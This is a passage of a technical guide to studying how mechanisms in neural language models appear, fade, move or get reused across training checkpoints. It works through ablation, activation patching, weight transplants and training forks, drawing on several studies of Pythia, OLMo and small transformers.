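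Measuring loss recovery at every checkpoint can reveal this problem. Loss recovery is 1 if the model predicts as well with the dictionary's reconstructed activations as with the real ones, and 0 if it predicts no better than with the layer's average activations. In this layer it was −0.33 at the end of training, so the reconstructions were worse than the average activations, and the deaths of dictionary features there were not evidence that the model had lost anything. A low effective rank alone doesn't show that a dictionary has failed. In one layer of the 410-million-parameter model, the rank fell to 6 but loss recovery was still 0.58. The raw increase in loss is also a poor measure at early checkpoints, because a bad reconstruction adds little loss when the model already predicts badly.

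Whatever the suspected cause, a probe can test whether the information is still in the later checkpoint. The researcher uses the old feature's firing as the label and fits a probe to the later checkpoint's original activations. If the probe predicts the firing better than it does with shuffled labels or untrained weights, the information is still there and the dictionary missed it. Even a good dictionary can miss information. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* reports that an SAE partly obscured a decision-quality signal in GPT-2, where a probe scored 0.288 on the activations and 0.255 on the SAE's features. If the probe fails as well, the feature is a strong candidate for ablation at the checkpoints where it used to fire.

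## Ablating and patching components at every checkpoint

A feature that is active at one checkpoint but absent from the final one may never have affected the output. To test whether it did, researchers can ablate the component at every checkpoint and plot its causal effect. For a transient mechanism, the curve should rise above its null level and then fall back. However, the rest of the network also changes between checkpoints, which can easily distort the curve.

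### The procedure

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia models make a verb agree with its subject in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". They used the 1-billion-parameter model and ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter model. Their method is a good one to copy:

1. Fix a set of test sentences in pairs, where the two sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.
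2. At each checkpoint, measure the baseline gap G, which is the average log probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.
3. Average each component's activations over a set of sentences, using the same checkpoint.
4. Replace one component's activations with that average (mean ablation) and measure the gap again.
5. Divide the drop by the baseline to get the component's necessity:

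Necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G

In the final 1-billion-parameter model, G was 3.48. Ablating one attention head lowered it to 1.15, so the head's necessity was 2.33/3.48, or 67%.

Yao and colleagues also measured sufficiency. Instead of an average, they inserted the component's activations from the other sentence in the pair, so that a head carrying information about a plural subject now carried information about a singular one:

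Sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

G_other is the gap between the same two verb forms when the model reads the other sentence. For this head, G_swapped was −1.25 and G_other was −3.48, which gives 4.73/6.96, or 68%. Each head's score was the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

The sentences used for the average need a balance of singular and plural subjects. If they all had plural subjects, the average would still carry the information that the subject is plural, and the ablation would remove almost nothing. The test sentences should also include some that the network handled well at its peak, because a set chosen only from sentences the final model handles well would leave out those it can no longer handle.

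#### Why each checkpoint needs its own average

Suppose that at step 2,000 a head adds 2.5 along some direction for plural subjects and 1.5 for singular ones. Replacing both values with their average, 2.0, removes only the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the head's average has fallen to 0.2 by the end of training, using that value at step 2,000 also removes a constant 1.8 that later layers may depend on. Any resulting damage would count as part of the head's effect on agreement.

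The error is zero at the last checkpoint and is likely to be largest at checkpoints far from it. A head that never helped with agreement could therefore seem to have had an early effect that faded, as a transient mechanism would. Setting activations to zero carries a similar risk, because it also removes the constant.

#### Small baselines

Dividing by the baseline makes checkpoints comparable only if the baseline is well above zero. At steps 256 and 512, the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. If G is 0.05 and an ablation lowers it to 0.01, the necessity is 80%, even though G fell by only 0.04. Yao and colleagues left such early checkpoints out of their head rankings for this reason.

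A behaviour that disappears also has a small baseline at the end of training, which is when the researcher wants to confirm that the behaviour is gone. It is best to plot the raw change, G − G_ablated, beside the ratio, and to ignore the ratio wherever G is no larger than its noise.

### Following one component or searching again

A researcher can measure one chosen component at every checkpoint or search each checkpoint for its most important components. Yao and colleagues scored every head at each checkpoint they studied. The table shows the three that mattered most in the 1-billion-parameter model, where L13 H7 means head 7 in layer 13.

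| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | Below 2% |
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Below 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

At step 2,000, the model already got 99.0% of the sentence pairs right, using heads other than L13 H7. Someone who found L13 H7 in the final model and traced it back would wrongly conclude that the agreement mechanism formed slowly, mostly after step 5,000. Following only L15 H7 would be just as misleading, because its decline would suggest that the model lost the ability, when it still got 94.8% of the pairs right at the end.

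Searching at every checkpoint reveals the handover, but a component near the cut-off can enter and leave the list through noise. The two approaches work well together if we search at every checkpoint, pool all the components found, and then measure each one at every checkpoint. In this model, pooling the top five heads from each of the seven checkpoints in the table gives nine of the 128 heads.

Searching every head is practical for a model this size. Each necessity or sufficiency measurement took one or two seconds on a single GPU, so scoring all 128 heads on both measures at all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take 11 to 22 hours, excluding model loading time. The model's multilayer perceptrons contain 131,072 neurons, which is too many to test individually this way. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons with a gradient-based estimate, which took about 40 seconds per checkpoint for one token position,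 and then tested the top-ranked ones by intervention.

### Lost roles and narrower circuits

A circuit can need fewer components over time even if none of them has stopped working. Yao and colleagues counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject's position were needed to reach at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 83 at step 5,000 and 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 and ended at 31. Later sets were largely subsets of earlier ones. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set.

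If a neuron leaves such a set, that is only weak evidence that it lost its role. If ten neurons each supply a tenth of an effect, any five of them supply 50% of it. If one of those five then grows until it supplies half the effect alone, the set shrinks to that neuron, and the other four drop out even though they still contribute.

A separate test suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Yao and colleagues built a small circuit for the final model from 18 neurons and L13 H7. Ablating it removed 78% of the agreement gap. Ablating L13 H7 together with every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, removed 83%. So the hundreds of neurons the circuit needed at step 2,000 added little by the end, at least in those layers and positions. As a group, they seem to have contributed only temporarily, though the study doesn't show how much any one of them ever mattered.

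The subset pattern is also weaker early in training. In the eight ordinary runs of the smaller model, only 43% to 73% of the neurons in the step-5,000 set had been in the much larger set at step 2,000, so the early circuit was gaining neurons as well as losing them.

The remaining two runs broke the pattern after sudden spikes in their training loss. In one, none of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 were among the 30 in the final set, even though the spike hadn't harmed agreement. In the other, only one of 35 neurons remained in the final set, and the model relearned much of the task. The neurons that dropped out are good candidates for components that lost a role, and a behavioural test would have missed the change in the first run.

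The evidence of a lost role is stronger for the heads. L15 H7 fell from 51.2% to 3.9%, and many of the neurons that had written to it switched to L13 H7. The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller runs, though how many runs a general claim would need is a separate statistical question.

#### Factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed a circuit in OLMo-7B that became wider during training. They tested 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada, at 40 checkpoints and in the final model. Patching required too much compute at this scale, so they traced information flow routes instead. This method works back through the network from the predicted token, keeping only connections whose estimated contribution exceeds a threshold. The analysis took about a day on eight GPUs.

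The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Hakimi and colleagues sorted them into roles, ranging from general heads to answer-specific heads. General heads contributed on average to more than a tenth of the tokens in the test sentences, while answer-specific heads reached that level only on the answers to particular facts. From one checkpoint to the next, a general head had a 95% chance of keeping its role, while an answer-specific head had a 48% chance of keeping its role and a 29% chance of becoming inactive.

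Many of these components may only appear transient because of noise around the threshold. Between the 20th and 40th checkpoints, heads switched from inactive to answer-specific 427 times and back 402 times. We would expect similar counts in both directions if many heads were close to the cut-off. Under the study's definition, a head can count as answer-specific if it appears in the route for just one fact.

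Hakimi and colleagues also point out that the answer-specific heads at the last checkpoint before the final model overlapped with those in the final model by only 0.2 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one). However, that checkpoint is from about step 200,000 and the final model is from step 651,581, so more than two-thirds of training happened between them.

The study can't show that the model forgot any facts, because the researchers kept only facts that the final model answered correctly with more than 75% probability. A traced contribution also doesn't establish that a head had a causal role. Ablating a few dozen answer-specific heads at the checkpoints where they were active, and again in the final model, would take fairly little compute and show which heads had a causal role and lost it.

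### Patching the peak checkpoint into the final one

Ablating the final model reveals little about a behaviour that has disappeared, because there is hardly any performance left to remove. Patching can test what would bring the behaviour back. Activation patching usually inserts activations from a run on a different input, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Patching between checkpoints keeps the input the same and inserts activations from a model with different weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses this approach to insert a specialised model's activations into a base model.

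For a vanished behaviour, the steps are:

1. Choose inputs that the peak checkpoint handles well and the final checkpoint handles badly.
2. Run the peak checkpoint on them and save the activations after every layer.
3. Run the final checkpoint on the same inputs, but after layer ℓ replace its activations at every position with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue.
4. Repeat for each layer and calculate the share of the lost accuracy that returns:

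R(ℓ) = (A_patched − A_final) / (A_peak − A_final)

If accuracy was 80% at the peak and 30% at the end, and a patch after layer 2 raises it to 70%, then R is 0.8. The patched run uses the peak checkpoint up to layer 2 and the final checkpoint after it. A high R therefore means that the later layers can still use the old signal and that much of the drop in accuracy comes from changes in the early layers. The patch doesn't show which weights changed. Testing that involves exchanging weights between the checkpoints instead of activations.

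Patching activations at only some token positions can show which positions carry a change between checkpoints, which patching every position at once cannot. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) investigates why fine-tuning made language models worse, on average, at judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In two models with a checkpoint for each stage of training, activations from the middle layers onward transferred the change between checkpoints when they came from positions after the text, such as those of the question, but not when they came from the text itself.

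#### When the representation no longer matches

Patching between checkpoints works only if the final network's later layers still read the directions that the peak checkpoint wrote to. If those directions have turned, the patch fails for the same reason a frozen probe does. In the small Pythia model that Ge and colleagues studied, most feature directions turned by nearly a right angle around step 1,000. A patch from step 512 into the final model would probably restore nothing, even if the later layers could still use the same information written in the new directions.

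A successful patch is therefore much more informative than a failed one. After a failure, it makes sense to patch from the peak checkpoint into one soon after it, then into later ones, to see whether the effect fades gradually as the representations diverge.

Inserting activations from another checkpoint can also change a model's behaviour regardless of what information they contain. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, controlled for this while studying addition in two post-training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B. Dalton tried to change one digit of a checkpoint's answer by inserting the other checkpoint's activations from a problem that differed in whether that digit's column received a carry. As a control, Dalton inserted the other checkpoint's activations for the original problem, which kept the carry the same.

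On 64 controlled problems, the main patch had almost no effect even within one checkpoint, at −0.006 and −0.016 nats. On 15 pairs that were more natural, the effects were small but positive. At layer 27, they were 0.29 and 0.27 nats within a checkpoint and 0.38 and 0.21 between checkpoints. Patching between these two checkpoints thus did no obvious harm, but 15 pairs are very few, and two stages of post-training may be much more alike than the peak and end of a pretraining run.

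A patch meant to restore a lost behaviour takes its activations from the same input, so the control has to take them from a different one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens. As a second control, it patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. If either control restores the behaviour as well as the real patch does, the patch hasn't isolated the mechanism.

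*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) offers tentative evidence that, even within a single model, some interventions may push activations outside their usual range and make the results unreliable. This risk is presumably greater when the activations come from another checkpoint.

### Three abilities that a small model lost

In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar used both patching and ablation on behaviours that had declined. They trained a language model with 11.5 million parameters on text resembling TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. Most of their tests of word associations gave stable, repeatable results across five random seeds. But in every seed, scores on three of their eight structural tests peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed.

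| Behavioural test | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Modal continuation | 87% | 66% |
| Adjective order | 89% | 64% |

Whether these abilities vanished or only weakened depends on what a model without them would score on each test. If guessing would score 50% on adjective order, a final score of 64% is a partial loss. The end-of-sentence result is the most dramatic and the one Li and Sreedhar investigated further.

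They trained two more seeds and compared the peak and final checkpoints of each. Patching the residual stream (the list of numbers that every layer reads and updates) pointed to blocks 0 to 2, the first three layers, and raised accuracy by 38.3 percentage points in seed 17 and 23.3 points in seed 99. If these seeds also lost about 50 points, as the original five did, the patches restored roughly three-quarters of the loss in seed 17 and half in seed 99.

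The evidence that early layers are involved is decent in one seed and suggestive in the other, with z-scores of 2.85 and 1.83. Only the first passes the usual two-sided 5% threshold of 1.96. If each z-score is the gain divided by its standard error, the standard error is about 13 points in both seeds, so the difference between the two gains could easily be chance. Choosing the best blocks after testing several would also inflate the z-scores.

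Ablating heads one at a time identified a single critical head in each seed, head 0 of block 0 in one and head 1 of block 0 in the other. Li and Sreedhar report this as a failure to replicate the head's identity. The mismatch matters less than this suggests, because heads in the same layer start from random weights and their numbering is arbitrary. The two seeds do match on the block, and comparing what the two heads attend to would better test whether they have the same function.

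The researchers then checked whether these heads had only deteriorated. They used direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a component's output raises or lowers each possible next token's logit, to predict the effect of ablation in three combinations of head and seed. Some heads had reversed and now worked against the correct answer. Ablating these heads in the final model had opposite effects on different tests, as expected if a head had been repurposed. Another head had only weakened, and ablating it brought no benefit. The results matched the predictions in all three cases. These components lost or reversed their role in a behaviour, unlike the agreement circuit, which narrowed.

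The early peak may have a simpler explanation that needs to be ruled out. Early in training, language models tend to predict a few common tokens, including full stops, almost everywhere. If the end-of-sentence test rewards predicting a full stop, a model that predicts too many would score well before it had learned anything about sentence endings, and its score would fall as it improved. Patching early activations into the final model could make it predict too many full stops again. Running the test on unfinished sentences would settle this, because a real mechanism should predict a full stop only where a sentence can end.

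Li and Sreedhar describe their result, which comes from one small model scale, as a source of hypotheses and make no claim about larger models. They also say they have located the collapse but not fully explained it.

### Backup components and joint ablation

Ablating a component can have little effect because another component compensates for it in the same forward pass, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair can make an important head look unimportant even at its peak, or make a head that still works look as if it has lost its role. Hakimi and colleagues chose information flow routes partly because the method avoids this problem by tracing contributions without removing anything.

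Ablating the suspected components together reveals a backup. In this invented example, head A produces most of a behaviour at an early checkpoint, but ablating it alone has almost no effect by the end of training. Each number is the loss of accuracy caused by an ablation.

| | A alone | B alone | Both | A's effect with B already removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
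| End, if B is a backup for A | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| End, if B has replaced A | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The last column is the loss from removing both heads minus the loss from removing B alone. It shows that A still works in the second row but has lost its role in the third. Ablating A alone gives almost the same result in both cases.

The agreement circuit looks more like a replacement. L13 H7 had a large effect of its own at the end of training, which a backup would not have. Yao and colleagues also swapped only the information that L15 H7 carried from the subject to the point where the model predicts the verb. This moved the final model's preference by only about 4% of the full shift. If L15 H7 still worked, giving it the wrong grammatical number should have pushed the output towards the wrong verb, even if another head could compensate when L15 H7 was ablated. Ablating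 L13 H7 first and then L15 H7 would be a more direct check.

Testing every pair takes too long. The 128 heads form 8,128 pairs, and measuring each pair's necessity at 154 checkpoints would take two to four weeks at one or two seconds per measurement. The nine heads in the pool form only 36 pairs, which would take about three hours at most. Ablating pairs can still miss a function that three or more heads can each perform, so it is also worth ablating the whole pool at once, then restoring one head at a time to see which can bring the behaviour back alone.

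Removing many heads can damage a model in ways unrelated to the behaviour. Each joint ablation therefore needs a comparison with ablations of equally large groups of random heads from the same layers at the same checkpoint. If removing nine random heads lowers accuracy by 0.30 and removing the pool lowers it by 0.35, the pool may have no special role, even if its effect is much larger than that of a single head.

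## Deciding whether a mechanism is gone, dormant, moved or reused

If ablating a component had a large effect at one checkpoint and has none at the last, the component has stopped contributing to the behaviour. The mechanism it belonged to may have had any of four fates:

- It is gone if nothing in the final network carries out its computation, even with competing mechanisms out of the way.
- It is dormant if its components still carry out the computation, but another mechanism overrides the result before it reaches the output.
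- It has moved if other components now carry out the same computation.
- Its parts are reused if they still do their old step, but within a different mechanism.

One head in a circuit may lose its function while another is reused, so it is safer to judge each component separately.

| Fate | Test | Result that supports it | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Ablate the competing mechanism in the final network | The old behaviour returns | Whether the old components produce it |
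| Moved | Ablate all the other components, singly and in groups | Some of them now have the effect | Whether they use the same algorithm |
| Reused | Transplant weights between the peak and final checkpoints | One part of the network determines the behaviour, and the other part is interchangeable | What the interchangeable part computes |
| Gone | All of the above | None of them finds the mechanism | Whether it left a trace |

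No test can directly show that a mechanism is gone, so that conclusion is only as reliable as the searches that failed to find it. If the final network relearns the behaviour faster than a fresh control, it may retain a trace of the mechanism, but this doesn't show that the mechanism still works.

### Ablating the competitor

Suppose mechanism A once produced a behaviour on 80% of the test prompts. Mechanism B then took over, and the final network shows the old behaviour on only 5%. These invented results would suggest that A is dormant:

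| Ablated in the final network | Prompts showing the old behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| B | 65% |
| As many random components from the same layers | 6% |
| B and the components of A | 7% |

The last row links the recovery to A. If the figure stayed at 65% in that row, something other than A would be producing the behaviour, perhaps a simple default that B had been overriding.

Removing the general algorithm from Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network did not bring back the memorised answers, so they were probably not dormant.

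If A and B share components, ablating B also damages A, so A's failure to recover is weak evidence that it is gone. In that case, the researcher should ablate only the parts of B that A never used, or transplant weights instead.

### Searching the other components

If the behaviour survives but its old components no longer affect it, the mechanism may have moved. Such moves seem common. In every Pythia model that Yao and colleagues examined, the set of three heads that mattered most for subject–verb agreement changed between step 2,000 and step 143,000.

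Ablation is the best way to search for a mechanism that may have moved, because a head's attention pattern and its function can develop at different times. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) classifies heads by their final attention patterns and then tests them at earlier checkpoints. In OLMo at step 1,000, the heads that would later attend to the first token affected the model's performance before their attention pattern had formed. In Pythia at step 512, the previous-token heads had their pattern but did not yet perform their function. Someone looking for a familiar pattern could therefore miss the head that has taken over the function, or choose one that does not perform it.

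The new components might also solve the task in a different way. A researcher can check this by testing what information they pass on. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* runs this test on the heads that direct the copying heads to the correct name in the Mary-and-John task. Removing positional information but keeping token information lowered the logit difference and shifted the copying heads' attention from the correct name to the repeated one. If the test gives this result for both the old head at its peak and the new head at the end of training, they probably do the same job.

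### How a network reused its induction heads

The most detailed study of reuse is *Strategy Coopetition*, Singh and colleagues' follow-up to their discovery that in-context learning (ICL) can fade. Their two-layer, attention-only transformer had eight heads per layer and represented each position with 64 numbers. They added flipped and rotated copies of the Omniglot characters to get 12,800 classes of 20 images each. Every training sequence contained two image-label pairs and a query image from the same class as one of the two labeled images.

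#### Separating the strategies

Four behavioural tests distinguished the strategies the network might use. In this example, training always gives character X the label 24 and character Y the label 25, and the query is X.

| Test | Context | Answer from ICL | Answer from the hybrid strategy | Answer from pure in-weights learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | X is 0, Y is 1 | 0 | A guess | A guess |
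| In-weights | Z is 30, W is 31 | A guess | A guess | 24 |
| Context-constrained | Z is 24, W is 31 | A guess | 24 | 24 |
| Flip | X is 25, Y is 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

The hybrid strategy is called context-constrained in-weights learning in full, because the remembered label has to appear in the context. The Flip test shows which strategy dominates when both are present, and pure ICL scores 1 while the hybrid scores 0. On every test except the in-weights one, the researchers compared only the two labels in the context, so guessing scored 50%.

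In-context learning (ICL) dominated early in training. The Flip score later fell past 50% to 0, while accuracy on the context-constrained test rose to 98.7%. Pure in-weights learning hardly developed. In a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the in-weights test was 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing. Without the context-constrained test, the model would have appeared to stop using context as ICL declined.

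By the end of training, the second-layer heads attended from the query to the label that the query had during training, and copied that label to the output. They did this regardless of which character the label now accompanied. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by manually setting the attention of one head at a time. Accuracy rose as the head gave more attention to the correct label.

A small direct route from input to output also contributed to performance. The network still scored 62.5% on the context-constrained test with every attention head ablated, so the null level for ablating heads on this test is about 62%, not 50%.

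The second layer depended heavily on the first, even though a one-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy by itself. Removing the first layer's contribution to the information the second-layer heads copied lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 59.3%, and removing its contribution to the keys, which determine how strongly each earlier position attracts attention, lowered it to 57.5%. Induction circuits have the same dependence between layers, so Singh and colleagues suspected that the two strategies shared components.

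#### Two transplants

To test this, they split the network into a first half (the input embedding and first layer) and a second half (the second layer and output weights). They then combined halves from different checkpoints of the same run, without further training.

In the first transplant, the researchers replaced the second half of each checkpoint with the second half of the final model. This hardly changed the behaviour of checkpoints from after the initial plateau. In the second transplant, they combined the first half of one checkpoint with the second halves of later checkpoints. The combined networks kept the strategy of the checkpoint that supplied the first half.

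Together, these results place the change of strategy in the first half. When the first transplant uses the checkpoint from the peak of ICL, it gives the final network its old first half and brings ICL back. Only part of the circuit had vanished: the first layer no longer attended to the previous token, but the second layer's induction heads could still support ICL.

The transplants show that the second halves are interchangeable on these tests, but they don't show what the second halves compute. Singh and colleagues think the first-layer heads learn to turn each label into a typical image of its class, which the second layer can match to the query as before, but they could not verify this directly. The second-layer heads look alike on average but differ on individual sequences, possibly because eight small heads have to store associations for 12,800 classes.

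Other heads also took over the role of the lost heads when those were switched off from the start of training. Ablating heads 1, 4 and 7 of the first layer between about 3 million and 15 million training sequences reduced ICL to chance. But retraining from the same starting weights with those three heads switched off throughout still produced ICL, which formed slightly later and faded somewhat more slowly.

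#### Changing what the network could learn

A transplant tests a finished set of weights. Singh and colleagues also used clamped training, which holds some weights fixed while the others learn, to find out how the two strategies affected each other's development.

A network trained from scratch on sequences that only in-context learning (ICL) could solve, with labels that changed from one context to the next, got stuck on a long plateau. When the second half of the network was clamped to the final weights of the ordinary run, ICL formed quickly. Weights that were serving the hybrid strategy could therefore help build ICL.

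However, those weights came from a run that had once used ICL, which might have shaped them. The researchers therefore trained another network on sequences that only the hybrid strategy could solve, and used the second half of that network instead. ICL formed only when the donor weights were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run. Earlier weights had not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised. In the ordinary run, the second half of the network remained usable until the end of training. The earlier ICL stage may have had a lasting effect on it, but the run's more varied training data could also explain the difference.

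They also took checkpoints from the hybrid-only run and continued training them on the ordinary data. ICL appeared temporarily if the checkpoint was early and never appeared if it was late. In the opposite experiment, they prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, and ICL did not form. The hybrid strategy still developed on much the same schedule, so the network did not need to develop ICL first, although it usually did.

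The title's "coopetition" refers to this mixture of cooperation through the second layer and competition over the first.

#### The toy loss

Singh and colleagues summarised the interaction in a small mathematical model that learns four vectors, a, b, c and d, by gradient descent:

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ₁) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α·‖a⊗d‖²

The starred vectors are the targets. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another, so an error in any one vector makes the whole product wrong. The first bracket is the error of ICL, which needs a, b and c. The second factor is the error of the hybrid strategy, which needs d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c stand for the second layer, while a and d stand for the two possible roles of the first. The last term, with strength α, penalises the first layer for having both roles at once, and μ₁ is a permanent disadvantage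 for ICL.

For example, suppose that μ₁ and α are both 0.1, as in the paper's simulations, that every target has length 1, and that b and c are already correct.

| State | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither strategy (a = 0, d = 0) | 1.1 × 1 = 1.1 |
| Only ICL (a = a\*, d = 0) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Both (a = a\*, d = d\*) | 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Only the hybrid strategy (a = 0, d = d\*) | 1.1 × 0 = 0 |

In-context learning (ICL) removes most of the loss, but only the hybrid strategy removes all of it. In the simulations, d was slower to learn because it had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20. The vector a therefore grew first and later shrank to zero. When μ₁ = 0, ICL alone can also bring the loss to zero, and in simulations with that setting, ICL stayed.

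Singh and colleagues designed this loss to produce a rise and fall, so seeing one is weak evidence for their explanation. Better evidence comes from a test based on that explanation. In ordinary training, ICL has to match the query to a different image of the same character, whereas the hybrid strategy matches it to a label that never changes. When the researchers removed this disadvantage by making the matching image in the context identical to the query, ICL persisted.

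#### How far the result extends

Using identical images also worked in a larger model with 12 layers, multilayer perceptrons and eight image-label pairs per sequence, where ICL showed no sign of declining. However, ICL had only partly faded by the end of the ordinary run used for comparison, so this result does not show that identical images prevented a complete loss. The transplant and clamped-training experiments used the two-layer network.

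Even at that size, the results depended on the architecture and the data. ICL did not emerge under two other common ways of encoding position. When the researchers added multilayer perceptrons and used only five images per character, ICL disappeared and later came back, which makes it hard to say how the network would eventually behave.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that a general solution can also fade in a one-layer transformer that never learns induction heads, and attributes the fading to a trade-off between loss and complexity. Shared induction heads may therefore explain how ICL faded in Singh and colleagues' network, but not why such fading happens elsewhere.

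*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) goes further and describes the fading as underfitting. In its analysis of networks trained on a limited set of tasks, the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one. A network can pass close to the general solution because it has not finished learning to memorise. If so, the early and late solutions are not always separate mechanisms, and asking where the early one went could be the wrong question. Researchers can use the two transplants to test for shared parts without assuming that the strategies are separate.

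### Exchanging layers in both directions

A deeper network can be divided at many points. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, tried dividing three speech-recognition models built on language models at every layer boundary. They had fine-tuned each model's text decoder on five Chinese dialects for 391 updates. With a learning rate of 0.0001, recognition collapsed in all three within the first few updates, though two soon recovered. At step 3, one of those two answered several different recordings by repeating the Chinese words for "today", "only" and "tomorrow". Yet the evaluation loss gave little indication of how severe the collapse was.

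For a network with L layers, the researchers combined the pretrained and fine-tuned weights at each boundary n in two ways:

- The forward exchange uses pretrained layers 1 to n and fine-tuned layers n + 1 to L.
- The reverse exchange uses fine-tuned layers 1 to n and pretrained layers n + 1 to L.

If pretrained layers restore recognition, the layers they replaced contributed to the failure. The reverse test, inserting fine-tuned layers into a working network, gives further evidence for the same region if the network then fails. Covering the first ten updates for three models and three learning rates required testing 5,520 mixed networks on 5,000 recordings each, so this method is suited to a few selected checkpoints.

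Around the worst point of a recoverable collapse, the pretrained and fine-tuned layers worked badly together. The depth of the problem varied between models and steps. By step 10, as recognition recovered, the layers generally worked together better. With a learning rate of 0.001, recognition never properly recovered, and no region of pretrained layers consistently restored it.

A mixture can fail even if neither half has lost a mechanism. The later layers may not use the directions that the earlier layers write to, which is also a problem for activation patching between checkpoints. Both mixtures then fail, even if both original networks work. We can attribute the change to one half only if one mixture works and the other fails. The exchange is therefore easiest to interpret when the representation at the boundary has changed little, as was apparently the case in the two-layer network.

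Wang and colleagues also tested whether the early collapse caused a more lasting loss, because the recovered models still recognised standard Mandarin less well than before fine-tuning. They kept a second copy of the model at its pretrained weights for ten steps, then gave it the original run's optimiser state. The copy began with one-eighth of the original run's updates and gradually switched to its own, returning to ordinary training after step 70. In both runs with a learning rate of 0.0001, the copy avoided the collapse, but its Mandarin errors later rose towards those of the original run. A single error curve had therefore contained both a temporary failure and a slower loss that didn't depend on it. Testing whether the slower loss was dormancy would still require looking for a competing mechanism and ablating it.

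### Perturbing a component and continuing training

A mechanism may disappear because training works against it or because training no longer maintains it. Ablating a component in a saved checkpoint measures only its current effect, so it cannot distinguish between these causes. To tell them apart, a researcher can fork the run, change the component in one copy and see whether further training restores it.

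McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, did this for massive activations. These are a few numbers in the residual stream, usually at the first token, that can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Each number in a position's list is a channel, and certain rows of the output matrices in each layer write to it. The procedure has four steps:

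1. Start from a full checkpoint, including the optimiser state, and freeze the learning rate at its current value.
2. Make copies in which the rows writing to the channel are multiplied by 0, 1 or 2 in every layer. Changing one layer is not enough, because several layers write to the same channel.
3. Train every copy for 200 to 300 steps on the same batches in the same order.
4. Compare the changed copies with the copy multiplied by 1, which serves as the control.

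The control matters because the component may be growing or shrinking anyway. Suppose a channel has a magnitude of 50, the fork doubles it to 100, and after 300 steps it is 64. If the control fell to 45 over the same steps, the gap between the copies has shrunk from 50 to 19, or by 62%. Comparing the forked channel with its original magnitude of 50 instead would give 72%, because that includes some of the shrinkage that happened without the fork.

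When researchers removed the largest channel in a 51-million-parameter language model, training rebuilt it. When they doubled the channel during its decline, training brought it back down. A random channel whose writing rows had a similar total size responded less, so training seemed to be regulating the largest channel in particular.

Better controls removed that impression. The random channel had similar weights but a much smaller activation, so McClendon and colleagues matched the size of the disturbance instead. They doubled the largest channel in one copy and scaled up the 16 largest channels together in another, raising the token's overall magnitude equally in both. Training removed 73% of the excess in the first copy and 71% in the second, so the response depended on the overall magnitude rather than on which channel was enlarged. They also required at least ten channels per group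 before reporting a difference, because two clear differences in smaller samples had disappeared with more data.

To find what made activations shrink, they ran longer forks from a checkpoint near the peak, training for 8,000 more steps with and without weight decay. At a constant learning rate, the median activation fell by 11% with weight decay and kept rising without it. The largest activation levelled off with weight decay but didn't fall, so weight decay explains the general decline better than it explains what happened to that one channel.

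For a transient mechanism, a researcher could fork the training run at the mechanism's peak and again during its decline, and remove the mechanism from each fork. If training rebuilds it in the first fork but not the second, the network has probably stopped benefiting from it. The researcher could also transplant the old weights into the final model and continue training. If the transplanted weights soon lose their function again while those in a control stay stable, training is working against the mechanism. This use is untested, since McClendon and colleagues studied activations that remained.

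The perturbation experiments also come only from the 51-million-parameter model. In fully trained Pythia models, the largest channels are far larger than the others, so there are no channels of similar size to use as a fair control. A dominant mechanism in a large model could pose the same problem.

### Testing for traces by relearning

A network that has lost an ability may relearn it faster than one that never had it. Psychologists call this difference "savings" and have used it since the nineteenth century to detect memories that people cannot consciously recall.

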